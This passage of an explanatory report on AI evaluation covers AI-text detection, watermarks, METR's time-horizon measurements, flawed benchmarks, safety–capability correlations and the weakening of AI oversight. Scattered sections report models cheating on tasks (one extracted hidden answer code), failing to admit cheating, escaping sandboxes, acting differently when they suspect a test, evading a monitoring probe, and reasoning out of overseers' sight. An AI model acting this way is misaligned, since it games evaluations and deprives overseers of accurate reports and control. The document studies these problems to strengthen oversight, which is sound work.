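Part of the variation between versions may also come from how much each model changed the text, since the same instructions may have led some models to edit more lightly than others. By one measure, GPT-5's rewrites were the least similar in meaning to the originals on average, and Pangram caught nearly all of them. Muse-Glimmer's were as similar as any version's and kept the largest share of the original numbers, and Pangram missed most of them. But the average similarity scores were close (0.90 out of 1 for GPT-5 and 0.95 for Muse-Glimmer), and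 a detector trained on Muse-Glimmer caught 97.4% of its rewrites, so they did have a recognizable style.

The instructions given to the models also affected detection. When Nakajima and Mizuno asked models only to "improve the clarity and coherence" of an abstract, detectors trained on the same model version caught a median of 75.9% of the results, compared with 97.3% for the bullet-point method with the same amount of data.

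Length probably contributed too, because a longer text gives a detector more evidence. The models in the October study were instructed to stay within 250 words, while the November documents averaged 751.

The choice of threshold only partly explains the differences in detection rates. In the October study, Pangram flagged 0.02% of human abstracts and the researchers' own detectors flagged about 1%, so Pangram was bound to miss more AI text. At a 5% false positive rate, detectors trained on earlier versions would have caught 57.9% of GPT-5 rewrites instead of 26.6%, but still only 14.0% of Muse-Glimmer rewrites. The frontier models in November were about as strict as Pangram, with false positive rates between 0.01% and 0.10%, yet they caught over 90% of all texts with AI prose.

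The studies also tested different detectors. The October study didn't include prompted frontier models, and the November study used a newer version of Pangram. An average over 24 datasets can also be high even if a detector misses most of one model's output. Running the November prompt on the October abstracts, version by version, would show how much of the gap comes from better judges and how much from easier texts. Until someone does that, the November result is good evidence that frontier models recognize fully generated text, but weaker evidence that they can screen edited manuscripts.

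### Unseen generators and small detectors

Other tests from 2026 support the October finding that high scores on familiar text don't carry over to unfamiliar text. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) compared several kinds of detector on two collections of answers to questions, one written by people and ChatGPT, the other by people and Mistral-7B, a small open model. It matched human and machine answers by length so that a detector couldn't succeed by flagging the longer ones.

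Small trained classifiers, with 66 to 184 million parameters, reached an AUROC of at least 0.994 on the kind of text they were trained on. All of them performed worse on the other collection of text. No detector in the study maintained its performance across both new generators and new topics.

Prompted models did worse in that comparison. The researchers tried open models with 1.1 to 14 billion parameters, and the best, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model told to reason step by step, reached 0.898. GPT-4o-mini reached 0.909 on one collection. A classifier a hundredth of the size could beat a prompted model if it had been trained on the generator's output. These prompted models are old by late-2026 standards, and the November results indicate that much stronger ones have closed the gap.

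A high AUROC again didn't guarantee a high detection rate. In the October study, an open detector called RADAR had an AUROC of 0.898 on rewrites by Llama 4 Maverick, yet caught only 17% of them at a 1% false positive rate. For each of the 23 versions, four open detectors that the researchers used without further training missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites. Two of these detectors, which use word probabilities, had median AUROCs of 0.65 and 0.67. In the work by Baidya and colleagues, perplexity tests had reached about 0.91 on answers that a model wrote from scratch.

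In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) built detectors from 30 measurable features of a text, such as its range of vocabulary, its readability and how often it repeats phrases. The detectors had an F1 score of 97.3 on one standard dataset and 80.3 on another, but they did much worse when the topics or generators changed. When the researchers analyzed individual verdicts, they found that the most important features differed markedly between the two datasets. The detectors had largely learned patterns specific to the dataset they were trained on, and a larger detector trained on the same data could make the same mistake.

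A company's own accuracy figures are hard to interpret without knowing which texts it tested. According to Pudasaini and colleagues, Turnitin, whose detector many universities use, claims to wrongly flag fewer than 1% of human-written documents, but even that rate could mean thousands of false accusations in a million honest essays.

### Images, audio and video

Detectors of synthetic media have had a similar problem with unfamiliar material. Researchers had usually tested them on laboratory collections, in which the fakes came from a few known generators. *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, a benchmark published in 2025, uses images, audio and videos that people shared online during 2024. Leading open detectors had roughly half the AUROC on it that they had on earlier benchmarks, for all three kinds of media. A detector that had scored near 1 would therefore do little better than guessing.

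Commercial detectors did better. Further training on the new material also recovered part of the open detectors' lost performance, as it had for text detectors, but neither group matched human forensic analysts.

Those results cover the fakes and detectors of 2024, and generators have changed a great deal since. They are still a good reason to distrust a laboratory score for any current detector. A shared video has often been compressed, cropped and recorded off a screen, and each step can erase the faint traces a detector relies on or add new ones.

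### Marks placed at the source

A watermark can be detected without recognizing machine style. In a common design for text, a secret key and the preceding token determine which half of the vocabulary is "green" before the model chooses each token. The model then slightly favors green tokens. Anyone with the key can count these tokens, though readers don't notice the difference.

A human-written text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7. If the watermark raises the green share to 70%, the text will contain about 140, which is 5.7 standard deviations above the average for human text. About one in 100 million human-written texts would contain that many by chance.

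This calculation doesn't depend on how capable the model is or how a person writes. Even if a model could imitate human prose perfectly, the count would still identify its output, because the watermark is designed to make that output differ from human text. A student whose style resembles a chatbot's has no more green tokens than anyone else, because the lists come from a secret key. Watermark detection therefore doesn't have to improve as models do, and it avoids the unfairness to particular writers.

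Watermarks work only as long as the mark survives. If another model paraphrases the text and only a quarter of the tokens keep the pattern, the expected count of green tokens falls from 140 to 110, which human writing reaches about 9% of the time. Pudasaini and colleagues also list paraphrasing as a weakness of watermarks. A short text, or one that can be worded in only a few ways, such as a line of code, leaves little room for a mark.

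Baidya and colleagues note that watermarking also requires the cooperation of whoever runs the model. People who download a model's weights can usually leave out the step that adds the mark. Nine of the 23 versions in the October study were open models that the researchers ran themselves. Watermarks would be easiest to avoid on these models, which include Muse-Glimmer, whose output was the most difficult to detect.

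Another approach is a signed provenance record. A camera or an image generator attaches a note on how the file was made, calculates a short code from the file's contents, and signs both with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if the picture or the note has changed. Better generators don't make the signature easier to forge.

But a screenshot does not keep the original record, and many ways of sharing a file remove it. As long as most genuine photographs also lack a record, a missing one proves nothing. A valid signature from a camera shows only that the camera took the picture, which may be a picture of a screen. Records are even less useful for text, because copying a paragraph into an email does not copy the record.

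## Cost records of expert human evaluation

Finding out what a new model can do still takes a lot of experts' time, even though GPT-6.1 Sol can screen 1,000 documents for AI authorship for $27. Experts write the test problems, work through them to establish how hard they are, and review any answers that a program can't score. Several groups have published the hours, prices and errors involved, which give a rough idea of how fast the time and money required grow.

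### Why better models cost more to test

An evaluator learns little from a test that the model passes completely. When models could do only ten minutes of a programmer's work, almost any programmer could try out a suitable task during a short break. Testing a model that can do two days' work requires tasks that take people several days, and fewer people are qualified to attempt them or judge the results.

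Errors in the test also matter more as models improve, so somebody has to recheck the failed problems more carefully. Suppose a test marks correct answers wrong on 5% of its problems. If a model solves half of the sound problems, the faulty ones cause about 10% of its failures. If it solves 95% of the sound problems, they cause just over half, and at 99% they cause 84%.

Suppose an evaluator wants 20 tasks at the limit of what the newest model can do, and has three experts complete each one. The experts earn $150 an hour, the rate that METR assumes for expert labor according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The limit starts at 16 hours and doubles every four months:

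| Time since the start | Hours per task | Expert hours in total | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 960 | $144,000 |
| 1 year | 128 | 7,680 | $1.2 million |
| 2 years | 1,024 | 61,440 | $9.2 million |
| 3 years | 8,192 | 491,520 | $74 million |

The cost grows eightfold a year even though the number of tasks and the hourly rate stay the same. If the guarded system's training compute grows fourfold a year, the cost exponent b is log 8 / log 4, or 1.5, so expert evaluation fails the cost measure by a wide margin. The example may understate the cost, since specialists who can do half a year's work in a narrow field may charge more than $150 an hour.

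A large AI company could pay $9.2 million, but hiring more people wouldn't make an attempt finish sooner. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a task as a coherent piece of work that can't easily be split into independent parts. After about 22 months in the example, one attempt takes four months of full-time work. By the time the expert finishes, the newest model can handle tasks twice as long.

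### How METR times people

METR's time horizon depends on knowing how long each task takes a person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe how the organization finds out:

1. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They attempt the tasks in the same computing environment as the AI.
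2. METR records their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and pays bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others.
3. The researchers take the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If two people need 2 and 8 hours, the length is 4 hours.
4. They run a model on all the tasks and fit a curve to its successes and failures.

The curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

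where t is the task's length, h is the model's time horizon, and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%.

The 2025 study used more than 800 human attempts totaling 2,529 hours. At $150 an hour, that labor would cost about $380,000, not counting bonuses or the work of writing the tasks. On HCAST, the source of most of the longer tasks, only 286 of about 460 attempts gave METR a usable time. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 HCAST tasks.

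Kwa and colleagues say that very few of the tasks carry a penalty for a single mistake, partly to keep down the cost of human attempts. Real work is often less forgiving, and a safety evaluator would particularly want to know how a model performs when one mistake has serious consequences.

A task's measured length also depends on who attempts it. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of METR's own software to fix the same problems. METR accepts that its times are probably too long for an expert who already knows the project. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the sample of people is too small and biased to support the conclusions others draw from it.

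*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* shows how much the quality of the human attempts can matter. Unlike METR, it defines the horizon as the point where the success curves of people and the model cross. If people with better incentives did about twice as well on METR's longest tasks, that point would fall to 35.9 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's definition is less sensitive because it uses people's success rates only indirectly, but it still relies on their times.

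People who will work without AI may also become harder to find. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes this problem in a separate study of how much AI speeds up software developers. Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up the work. METR concluded that the study's method had become unreliable.

### The ceiling at 16 hours

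In January 2026, METR released a larger set of tasks so that it could measure stronger models. It more than doubled the number of long tasks, but the number with measured human times fell:

| | March 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |

METR estimated the lengths of the other 26 long tasks. This saved hundreds of hours of expert labor, but it means measurements of the strongest models depend most on the least certain task lengths. By the end of February, METR was describing even the larger set as nearly saturated.

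On May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR had already acknowledged in January that its task set had relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do. With so few, luck can strongly affect the measurement. If a set had only five tasks near the top of its range, each taking 20 hours, and β were 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would solve 2.2 of them on average, and one with a 64-hour horizon would solve 3.8. But the weaker model would solve at least four about 13% of the time, so it could be mistaken for the stronger one.

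METR runs each task six times, but GPT-5 either always succeeded or always failed on about two-thirds of the tasks near its time horizon, so running each task more often doesn't help much. METR needs more long tasks, which are more expensive than short ones.

The uncertainty was already large in February, when METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, which left METR with little evidence for an upper limit. METR's March 2026 analysis also suggests that correcting for uncertain task lengths could lower the horizons of the most capable models by about 30%, though the true correction might be anywhere from 0% to 60%.

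Then a model cheated its way out of range. In METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR counts such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
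| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several long tasks, so a few compromised tasks can undo much of what METR gained by adding new tasks.

METR published its next update on November 20. The post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and others that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set. These additions should raise the ceiling on what the test can measure, but longer tasks make it more expensive to replace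 the estimates with measured times.

### Mistakes in expert tests

Hard problems can still contain errors. When METR revised its tasks in January, it removed 15 of the original 170 and changed another 53, or 40% in total. Most of these tasks had confusing instructions, were easy to cheat on, or had scoring errors, although some changes only corrected the estimated human time. The revision raised METR's estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%.

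FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of research-level mathematics problems, had a similar problem. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) corrected errors in 42% of the collection's problems. The hardest tier, which began with 50 problems, now has 43. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on that tier and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch declared the tier saturated. The corrected problems had been useful for measuring the best models for about three months.

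Faulty problems had also distorted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test in which models fix bugs in real software. In February 2026, OpenAI audited the 138 problems that models often failed. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that reject correct solutions, which makes scores too low. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which can inflate their scores.

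Some ways of making a test harder also raise its share of faulty questions. Kwa and colleagues note that Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, was filtered to remove those that leading models could answer. Suppose that 5% of submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and models solve 80% of the sound ones. The filter keeps nearly all the faulty questions but only a fifth of the sound ones, so about 21% of the remaining questions are faulty. Experts then have to find those errors among questions chosen for being difficult.

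Security tests can also require expensive material. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal, chief executive of the evaluation company EquiStamp, describes a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark. Models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished vulnerabilities. Canal says that information about a single one can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, information about 50 vulnerabilities would cost $2.5 million to $5 million, excluding the cost of building the test.

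One AI company suggested that its model could find new vulnerabilities on the open internet instead. That would be much cheaper, but the test would include only vulnerabilities the model can find, so it couldn't show the limits of the model's ability.

### Time and access

Outside evaluators also have little time with each model. Some told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks before a release. They often share a single connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits. Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan says this is partly because companies provide access voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them.

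METR's September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 used five tasks, and Anthropic gave METR access for 10 business days. A full time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, because the software breaks, some tasks need repairs, and several people check any runs that look like cheating. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes METR as a 30-person nonprofit that relies mainly on private philanthropy and gets free computing credits from AI companies. In May, METR had not published time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

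Evaluators could learn more with more time and access. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes how METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR interviewed staff and saw test scores for three unreleased models, information that a short test of a public model could not have provided. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most convincing, so readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgment. The examination also took slightly longer than the interval between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2.

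Experiments with human participants can take even longer. In mid-2025, researchers ran a randomized laboratory trial with 153 novices to test whether AI models helped them with biology, and published the results in February 2026. By then, models had improved substantially on software tasks. METR estimated a time horizon of about 2 hours for OpenAI's o3, a leading model in the spring of 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released the same month as the trial results. Software skill may not translate into help in a laboratory, so the trial remains useful as a baseline, but a developer deciding whether to release a 2026 model couldn't assume that the results still applied.

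Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that outsiders should test models during training instead of just before release. This would give evaluators a head start and might catch dangerous behavior before the developer uses the model internally. Evaluators would still have to repeat some tests on the finished model.

### Ways to use fewer expert hours

Sampling can limit the number of answers experts need to review. If they check 60 randomly chosen answers and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%, whether the model produced 700 answers or 7 million. But sampling doesn't shorten each review, and rare failures require much larger samples. To show with the same confidence that a failure occurs in fewer than one answer in 10,000, experts would need to check about 30,000 answers and find no failures.

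Automated grading saves more labor, and METR's original tasks all used it. But human reviewers still have to investigate possible cheating, and a program can only score what someone has specified. METR reports that AI agents perform substantially worse when graders judge the work as a whole. AI critics could help with those judgments, within the limits found in the experiments described earlier.

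Models may also be able to write parts of the tests, but the results so far are poor. In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff to score. The staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks require the kind of judgment that evaluators would most like to automate.

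Evaluators can also use work that people have already done. For its "expenditure horizon", METR chose a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model, in which volunteers had made 82 recorded improvements. The Decoder reports that METR interviewed two leading contributors and separately had an AI model estimate the effort. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at METR's assumed rate. METR calls the figure very uncertain. Most of the contributors' time had gone into failed ideas, which a record of successful improvements leaves out. METR didn't have to hire people to repeat the work, but it still allowed up to $10,000 in computing and operating costs for each AI run.

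Formal proof removes most of the reviewers' work where it applies. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A computer can check every step of such a proof, however capable the model that wrote it. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim and judge whether the result is interesting, but doesn't have to follow the whole argument.

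OpenAI warns that the results in the manuscripts without formal proofs could contain errors. Suppose there were 300 such manuscripts, and each needed two specialists for a week. Reviewing them all would take 600 weeks of work, or about 12 years for one person. Many mathematicians could share the work, but only if they knew the relevant fields, and the same model could produce another 300 manuscripts before they finished.

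## Surveys of models, papers and experts

New tests take so much expert time that some researchers look for trends in evidence that already exists. They compare scores across dozens of models, count publications, or interview people who build and test safety tools. A survey covers more than a single experiment does, but researchers can't control how the models or papers differ.

### Safety scores across dozens of models

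In *Safetywashing*, the founding study of this kind, Ren and colleagues examined whether models get better safety scores simply by becoming more capable. They collected results for 27 base models and 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and common sense. From these they calculated the general capability score described earlier, which accounted for 78% of the variation in the base models' results and 71% in the chat models'. Llama-3 70B had a capability score of 4.58, and a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters had a score of −7.56.

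They then ran the models on safety benchmarks, converted the results so that higher scores meant safer, and calculated the rank correlation between safety and capability. A correlation of 100% means that the more capable of any two models always has the safer score, and −100% means that the less capable one always does. For comparison, scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. The 12 capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low.

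| What the benchmark tests (chat models) | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognizing wrong conduct (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Language problems written to fool older models (ANLI) | 81.5% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Graduate-level science, used in oversight experiments (GPQA) | 77.7% |
| Equal treatment in decisions such as loans (Discrim-Eval) | 33.2% |
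| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Resisting jailbreaks refined by an AI attacker | −42.8% |
| Avoiding ethical violations in text adventures (MACHIAVELLI) | −53.0% |
| Not repeating the user's opinion (sycophancy) | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. Comparing the benchmarks with training compute, which was known or estimated for 21 of the chat models, gave similar results.

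In these results, more capable models were better at recognizing wrong conduct but not at avoiding it. Ren and colleagues suggest a possible distinction between what a model knows and what it tends to do, but warn against relying on it without measuring each new benchmark. A judge or critic mainly needs to recognize faults, so the top rows support the premise that more capable models make better checkers. However, a sycophantic judge could still approve an answer even when it detects possible faults.

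The bottom row covers the AI systems being secured. More capable models contain more dangerous knowledge that a misuse classifier has to keep from dangerous users. But the study doesn't measure skill at checking and dangerous knowledge on a common scale, so we can't calculate a pace ratio from it.

### How far to trust the correlations

A rank correlation ignores the size of an improvement. If five models, in order of capability, scored 60.0, 60.1, 60.2, 60.3 and 60.4 on a safety benchmark, the correlation would be 100% even though the gain was trivial. Ren and colleagues therefore also looked at slopes. MACHIAVELLI scores, for instance, hardly changed between models despite the fairly strong negative correlation.

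Twenty-six models is also a small sample. If they were independent, the 95% interval for human-written jailbreaks would run from about −63% to 10%, so capability may have made no difference. For sycophancy it would run from about −84% to −37%, so the relationship is very likely negative. But several of the models come from the same families, so the true intervals are probably wider.

The models also differ in more than capability. One company may have trained its models more heavily to refuse dangerous requests, and a very weak model may appear to resist a jailbreak because it can't write usable instructions for anything. Changing capability while holding everything else fixed would take an experiment.

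Some scores combine safety and skill in a way that makes the correlation almost inevitable. The Brier score, a common test of whether a model's stated confidence can be trusted, is an example. For a model that always states the same confidence on yes-or-no questions, it is

Brier score = (confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

and lower is better. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Its confidence is exactly right, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A second model is always 80% confident but right 90% of the time, which gives 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. The second model gets the much better score, although only the first reports its confidence correctly. In the study, Brier scores correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, while a measure based on the first term alone correlated at 20.1%. This would matter to a developer that sends answers to a human reviewer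 whenever the model says it is unsure.

Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing methods on a single model, but Ren and colleagues find that such norms tend to erode. For example, the bias benchmark BBQ includes plain comprehension questions as a contrast to its ambiguous ones. Scores on the plain questions have a 76.8% correlation with capability, yet developers including Google DeepMind have reported them as safety results.

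### When a rising score is good news

Ren and colleagues use the word "safetywashing" for presenting ordinary capability gains as safety progress. By that standard, a benchmark whose scores rise with capability is a poor target for safety research. On the shared-progress view, this rise is welcome because the developer gets the improvement without extra work.

Ren and colleagues accept that a property that correlates with capability will probably improve in later models, and they advise safety researchers to work on problems that scaling won't solve. They deny that this improvement makes AI safer overall, because models also gain knowledge useful for weapons.

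The study provides less evidence about separate safety tools. Nearly all its results describe the answers of the models that such tools are meant to guard. It leaves out transparency, anomaly detection and hidden backdoors, which many of the tools in the preceding sections address, because those areas had no well-established benchmarks.

The most useful result from Ren and colleagues for judging tools is that fixed tests and attacks designed for a particular model gave different pictures of progress. In the image classifiers they compared alongside language models, scores on a fixed collection of difficult photographs correlated almost perfectly with general accuracy (97.9%). Resistance to an attack that calculates small changes to each image to fool the model being tested correlated negatively with accuracy (−41.8%). In the experiments on reward models, scores on fixed tests were also a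 poor guide to what happened once a policy trained against those models. The two kinds of study have different weaknesses, so their agreement is more convincing than either result alone.

All of these language models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers can train directly against sycophancy or jailbreaks, so the negative correlations may not hold for today's models. Two newer results on narrower questions are also mixed. Models' accuracy when prompted to detect AI text closely tracked their capability, while the safety of robot plans improved less than half as fast as their feasibility.

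### Reports from one generation to the next

In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak writes that alignment is improving, but not enough for the higher stakes. He bases this partly on how well models follow their developers' written specifications. He considers dishonesty, reward hacking and vulnerability to attacks unsolved. His graphs illustrate intuitions, so they don't measure the size of the shortfall. Following a specification also takes skill, so some of the improvement he describes may be the capability-driven kind that Ren and colleagues warn about.

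Barak's explanation of why alignment kept improving is more useful. He argues that AI has passed the level at which people can supervise it reliably and at scale. Alignment could have stopped improving then, because RLHF depends on human judgments, but models have been able to monitor other models. He considers this perhaps the most important good news in AI safety so far. He expects that if models began to scheme, even measuring their alignment would be hard, because they already understand a good deal about their own situation.

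Barak also rejects the idea that current alignment is good enough to hand the problem over to an automated researcher. He expects the work to take many rounds of experiments, with AI as an assistant, while companies keep deploying models in higher-stakes settings. Anthropic later had success with automated researchers, but those agents depended on benchmarks that people had built, so the result doesn't refute his view.

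One of the most useful things for a monitor to read is a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that this works partly because models have to write out their reasoning to complete some tasks. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, says in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that standard designs can't carry out a long sequence of reasoning without writing it down. Even then, the text is an incomplete record, as the traces of Claude's arithmetic showed.

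How well this kind of monitor works depends on the model it watches as well as on the monitor itself. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI compared how easily a monitor could detect misbehavior from different models' written reasoning. At the highest reasoning settings, OpenAI's models tended to be easier to monitor than other companies' models, though this comparison covered only tests without tools. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the written reasoning of a later model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor.

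One model isn't enough to establish a trend, but progress that improves both models and monitors may not repair this kind of loss. A more capable monitor can notice subtler hints in the text, but no reader can find the relevant step there if the model no longer writes it down, just as no detector can separate two sources that produce the same text. The developer would have to look elsewhere, for example at activations or actions.

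Tests by the UK AISI suggest that models' written reasoning already leaves out a good deal. The institute tested models for cheating, or completing a task by unintended or unauthorized means, and every one tried to cheat. The models didn't reliably admit it when asked, and often hadn't reasoned about it in their chain of thought.

### How much safety research needs the newest models

Publications provide another kind of evidence about the shared-progress view. If safety advances depend on capability advances, many important papers should have required frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

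In 2026, a reviewer tested this on 521 safety papers and blog posts published between 2019 and 2025. GPT-5.6 Sol read each one and rated how much its central result depended on frontier models. It was able to rate 477 of them:

| Rating | All 477 publications | 96 highly cited ones |
|---|---|---|
| Needed no AI model, or only non-frontier models | 64.4% | 44.8% |
| More capable models helped, but weren't necessary | 32.9% | 47.9% |
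| Needed frontier models | 2.7% | 7.3% |

"Highly cited" here means roughly the top quarter by citations per year. The shares also differed by field. All 43 theory papers were in the first row, as were 86.5% of the 104 interpretability papers. More capable models had helped with 62.5% of the work on evaluations and benchmarks. Control and monitoring had the largest share that needed frontier models, at 8.9%. That makes sense, because a method for containing an untrustworthy model is hard to test on a model too weak to get around the method.

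These figures contradict the strong claim that safety researchers generally need frontier models. They don't show whether safety tools keep pace, because the ratings describe what researchers needed to get a result, not how well the method works on later models. A paper that introduces a new sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 would count as needing no frontier model, but the tool could still fall behind because larger models need larger dictionaries for the same error. A tool whose development did require a frontier model might also work badly on the next one.

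A better test would be to apply methods published on older models to current ones at a fixed false positive rate and count how many still work. Several experiments on activation probes already do this for small model updates.

The reviewer checked only ten of the ratings by hand and agreed with five. In the other five, the reviewer's rating and GPT-5.6 Sol's differed by one level, and GPT-5.6 Sol's was higher in four. None of the ten was in the top category, so the check provides almost no evidence about the 2.7% figure.

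The reviewer also had the model rate the same 100 publications under three sets of instructions. The model rated none as needing frontier models under the default instructions, five under instructions that favored finding such a need, and none under instructions that favored the opposite. The true share is therefore probably small, but the decimals in the 2.7% and 7.3% figures don't mean much, because those figures represent only 13 and seven publications.

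The sample came from three annual overviews of the field, which can't include unpublished work inside AI companies. Researchers there have the earliest access to frontier models and are likely to depend on them most. Citations are also an imperfect measure of importance, because a paper on a famous new model may attract citations because of the model. This could explain part of the difference between the two columns.

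### Twenty-five interviews about losing oversight

Experts can describe problems that no benchmark or publication count would reveal. In *Loss of Oversight* (2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute drew on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, governments, nonprofits and universities. They added a literature review and their own analysis to work out which properties of today's AI systems make oversight possible, and how those properties could disappear. They found more than twenty ways that current oversight could degrade, including these:

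| What overseers use | Why it works today | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Models reason in readable text | Reasoning moves into hidden internal states |
| Actions | Harmful actions are often obvious | Tasks become too complex for people to judge |
| Tests before release | Models have a limited ability to game them | Models recognize tests and behave differently |
| Memory | Systems store notes as text | Systems store memories as numbers, or keep updating their weights |
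| Activations | People can interpret many internal concepts | Concepts change during training |

The team rated each problem's likelihood and severity. "Likely" means a 55% to 75% chance that the problem reaches its stated severity before AI fully automates AI research. The highest severity means the problem would largely disable one channel of oversight, with no clear substitute. The team concluded that oversight will probably degrade unless developers act, and that newer methods aren't yet mature enough to compensate.

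In a separate post, Taylor, the lead researcher, gives a more favorable personal view of the present. He thinks overseers can usually catch a model that deliberately does something bad, sometimes because the model admits it. He thinks they can also usually find a hidden goal if the model is aware of it, but that isolated backdoors the model doesn't know about are much harder to find. His confidence about admissions is hard to reconcile with the institute's own cheating tests, in which models didn't reliably report what they had done. Perhaps he means that overseers can catch a model at least once, not every time.

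The number of pathways means little by itself, since splitting one pathway into two would raise the count. The chance that at least one occurs also depends heavily on how they are related. If twenty pathways each had a 10% chance of occurring and were independent, the chance of at least one would be 88%. If they always occurred together, it would be 10%. Taylor recommends research on which monitoring methods are likely to fail together. This would help replace such hypothetical numbers with measured ones.

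Interviews can uncover failure modes, but they are a poor way to estimate rates. The interviewees weren't a random sample, and many had presumably read the same papers, so their agreement isn't 25 independent pieces of evidence. Some of what they said matches the experiments. Taylor and colleagues report that developers have started to deploy simple probes, while more ambitious ways of reading a model's internals remain experimental. The cost records of misuse classifiers and the case studies of circuit tracing support the same conclusion.

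### Where the experts disagree

The interviewees disagreed about whether developers will adopt latent reasoning, in which a model reasons internally instead of writing its reasoning down. Adopting it would remove one of the strongest sources of oversight. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that, all else equal, developers prefer designs that require written reasoning until interpretability offers similar insight. That recommendation doesn't cover a latent-reasoning design that is much cheaper or more capable, which would tempt companies to switch.

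They also disagreed about whether it is enough to watch what a model does. An overseer can block a suspicious action, undo it, or have the model try again, without knowing why the model chose it. If this works well enough, the loss of written reasoning becomes less serious. If it doesn't, developers need better evidence before release that the model is aligned.

Some of that evidence comes from honeypots, staged situations that give a model a chance to misbehave. Experts disagree about how to interpret good behavior in a honeypot. For example, Mythos 5.2 escaped its sandbox less often than its predecessors but also voiced more suspicion that it was being tested.

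A fourth dispute concerns training models to help their overseers, for example by admitting mistakes or explaining their reasoning honestly. Many of the experts thought this could become central to oversight. Others doubted that honesty learned in training would carry over to real use, because a model might learn to be honest only where training rewards it. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers keep the most informative monitoring methods out of training and use them as an independent check. The probe experiments support this advice, since a model trained against a frozen probe learned to get past it.

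A related dispute outside the interviews is whether oversight can grow with the amount of work that AI does. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticizes a Google DeepMind argument that relies on overseeing AI at least as closely as human employees are overseen. It objects that companies have a financial incentive to relax oversight, that people check less as they come to trust AI, and that the capacity to review work is unlikely to grow with the volume of AI output. It also warns of a circular dependence if AI systems help write the monitors and logging software that later oversee AI.

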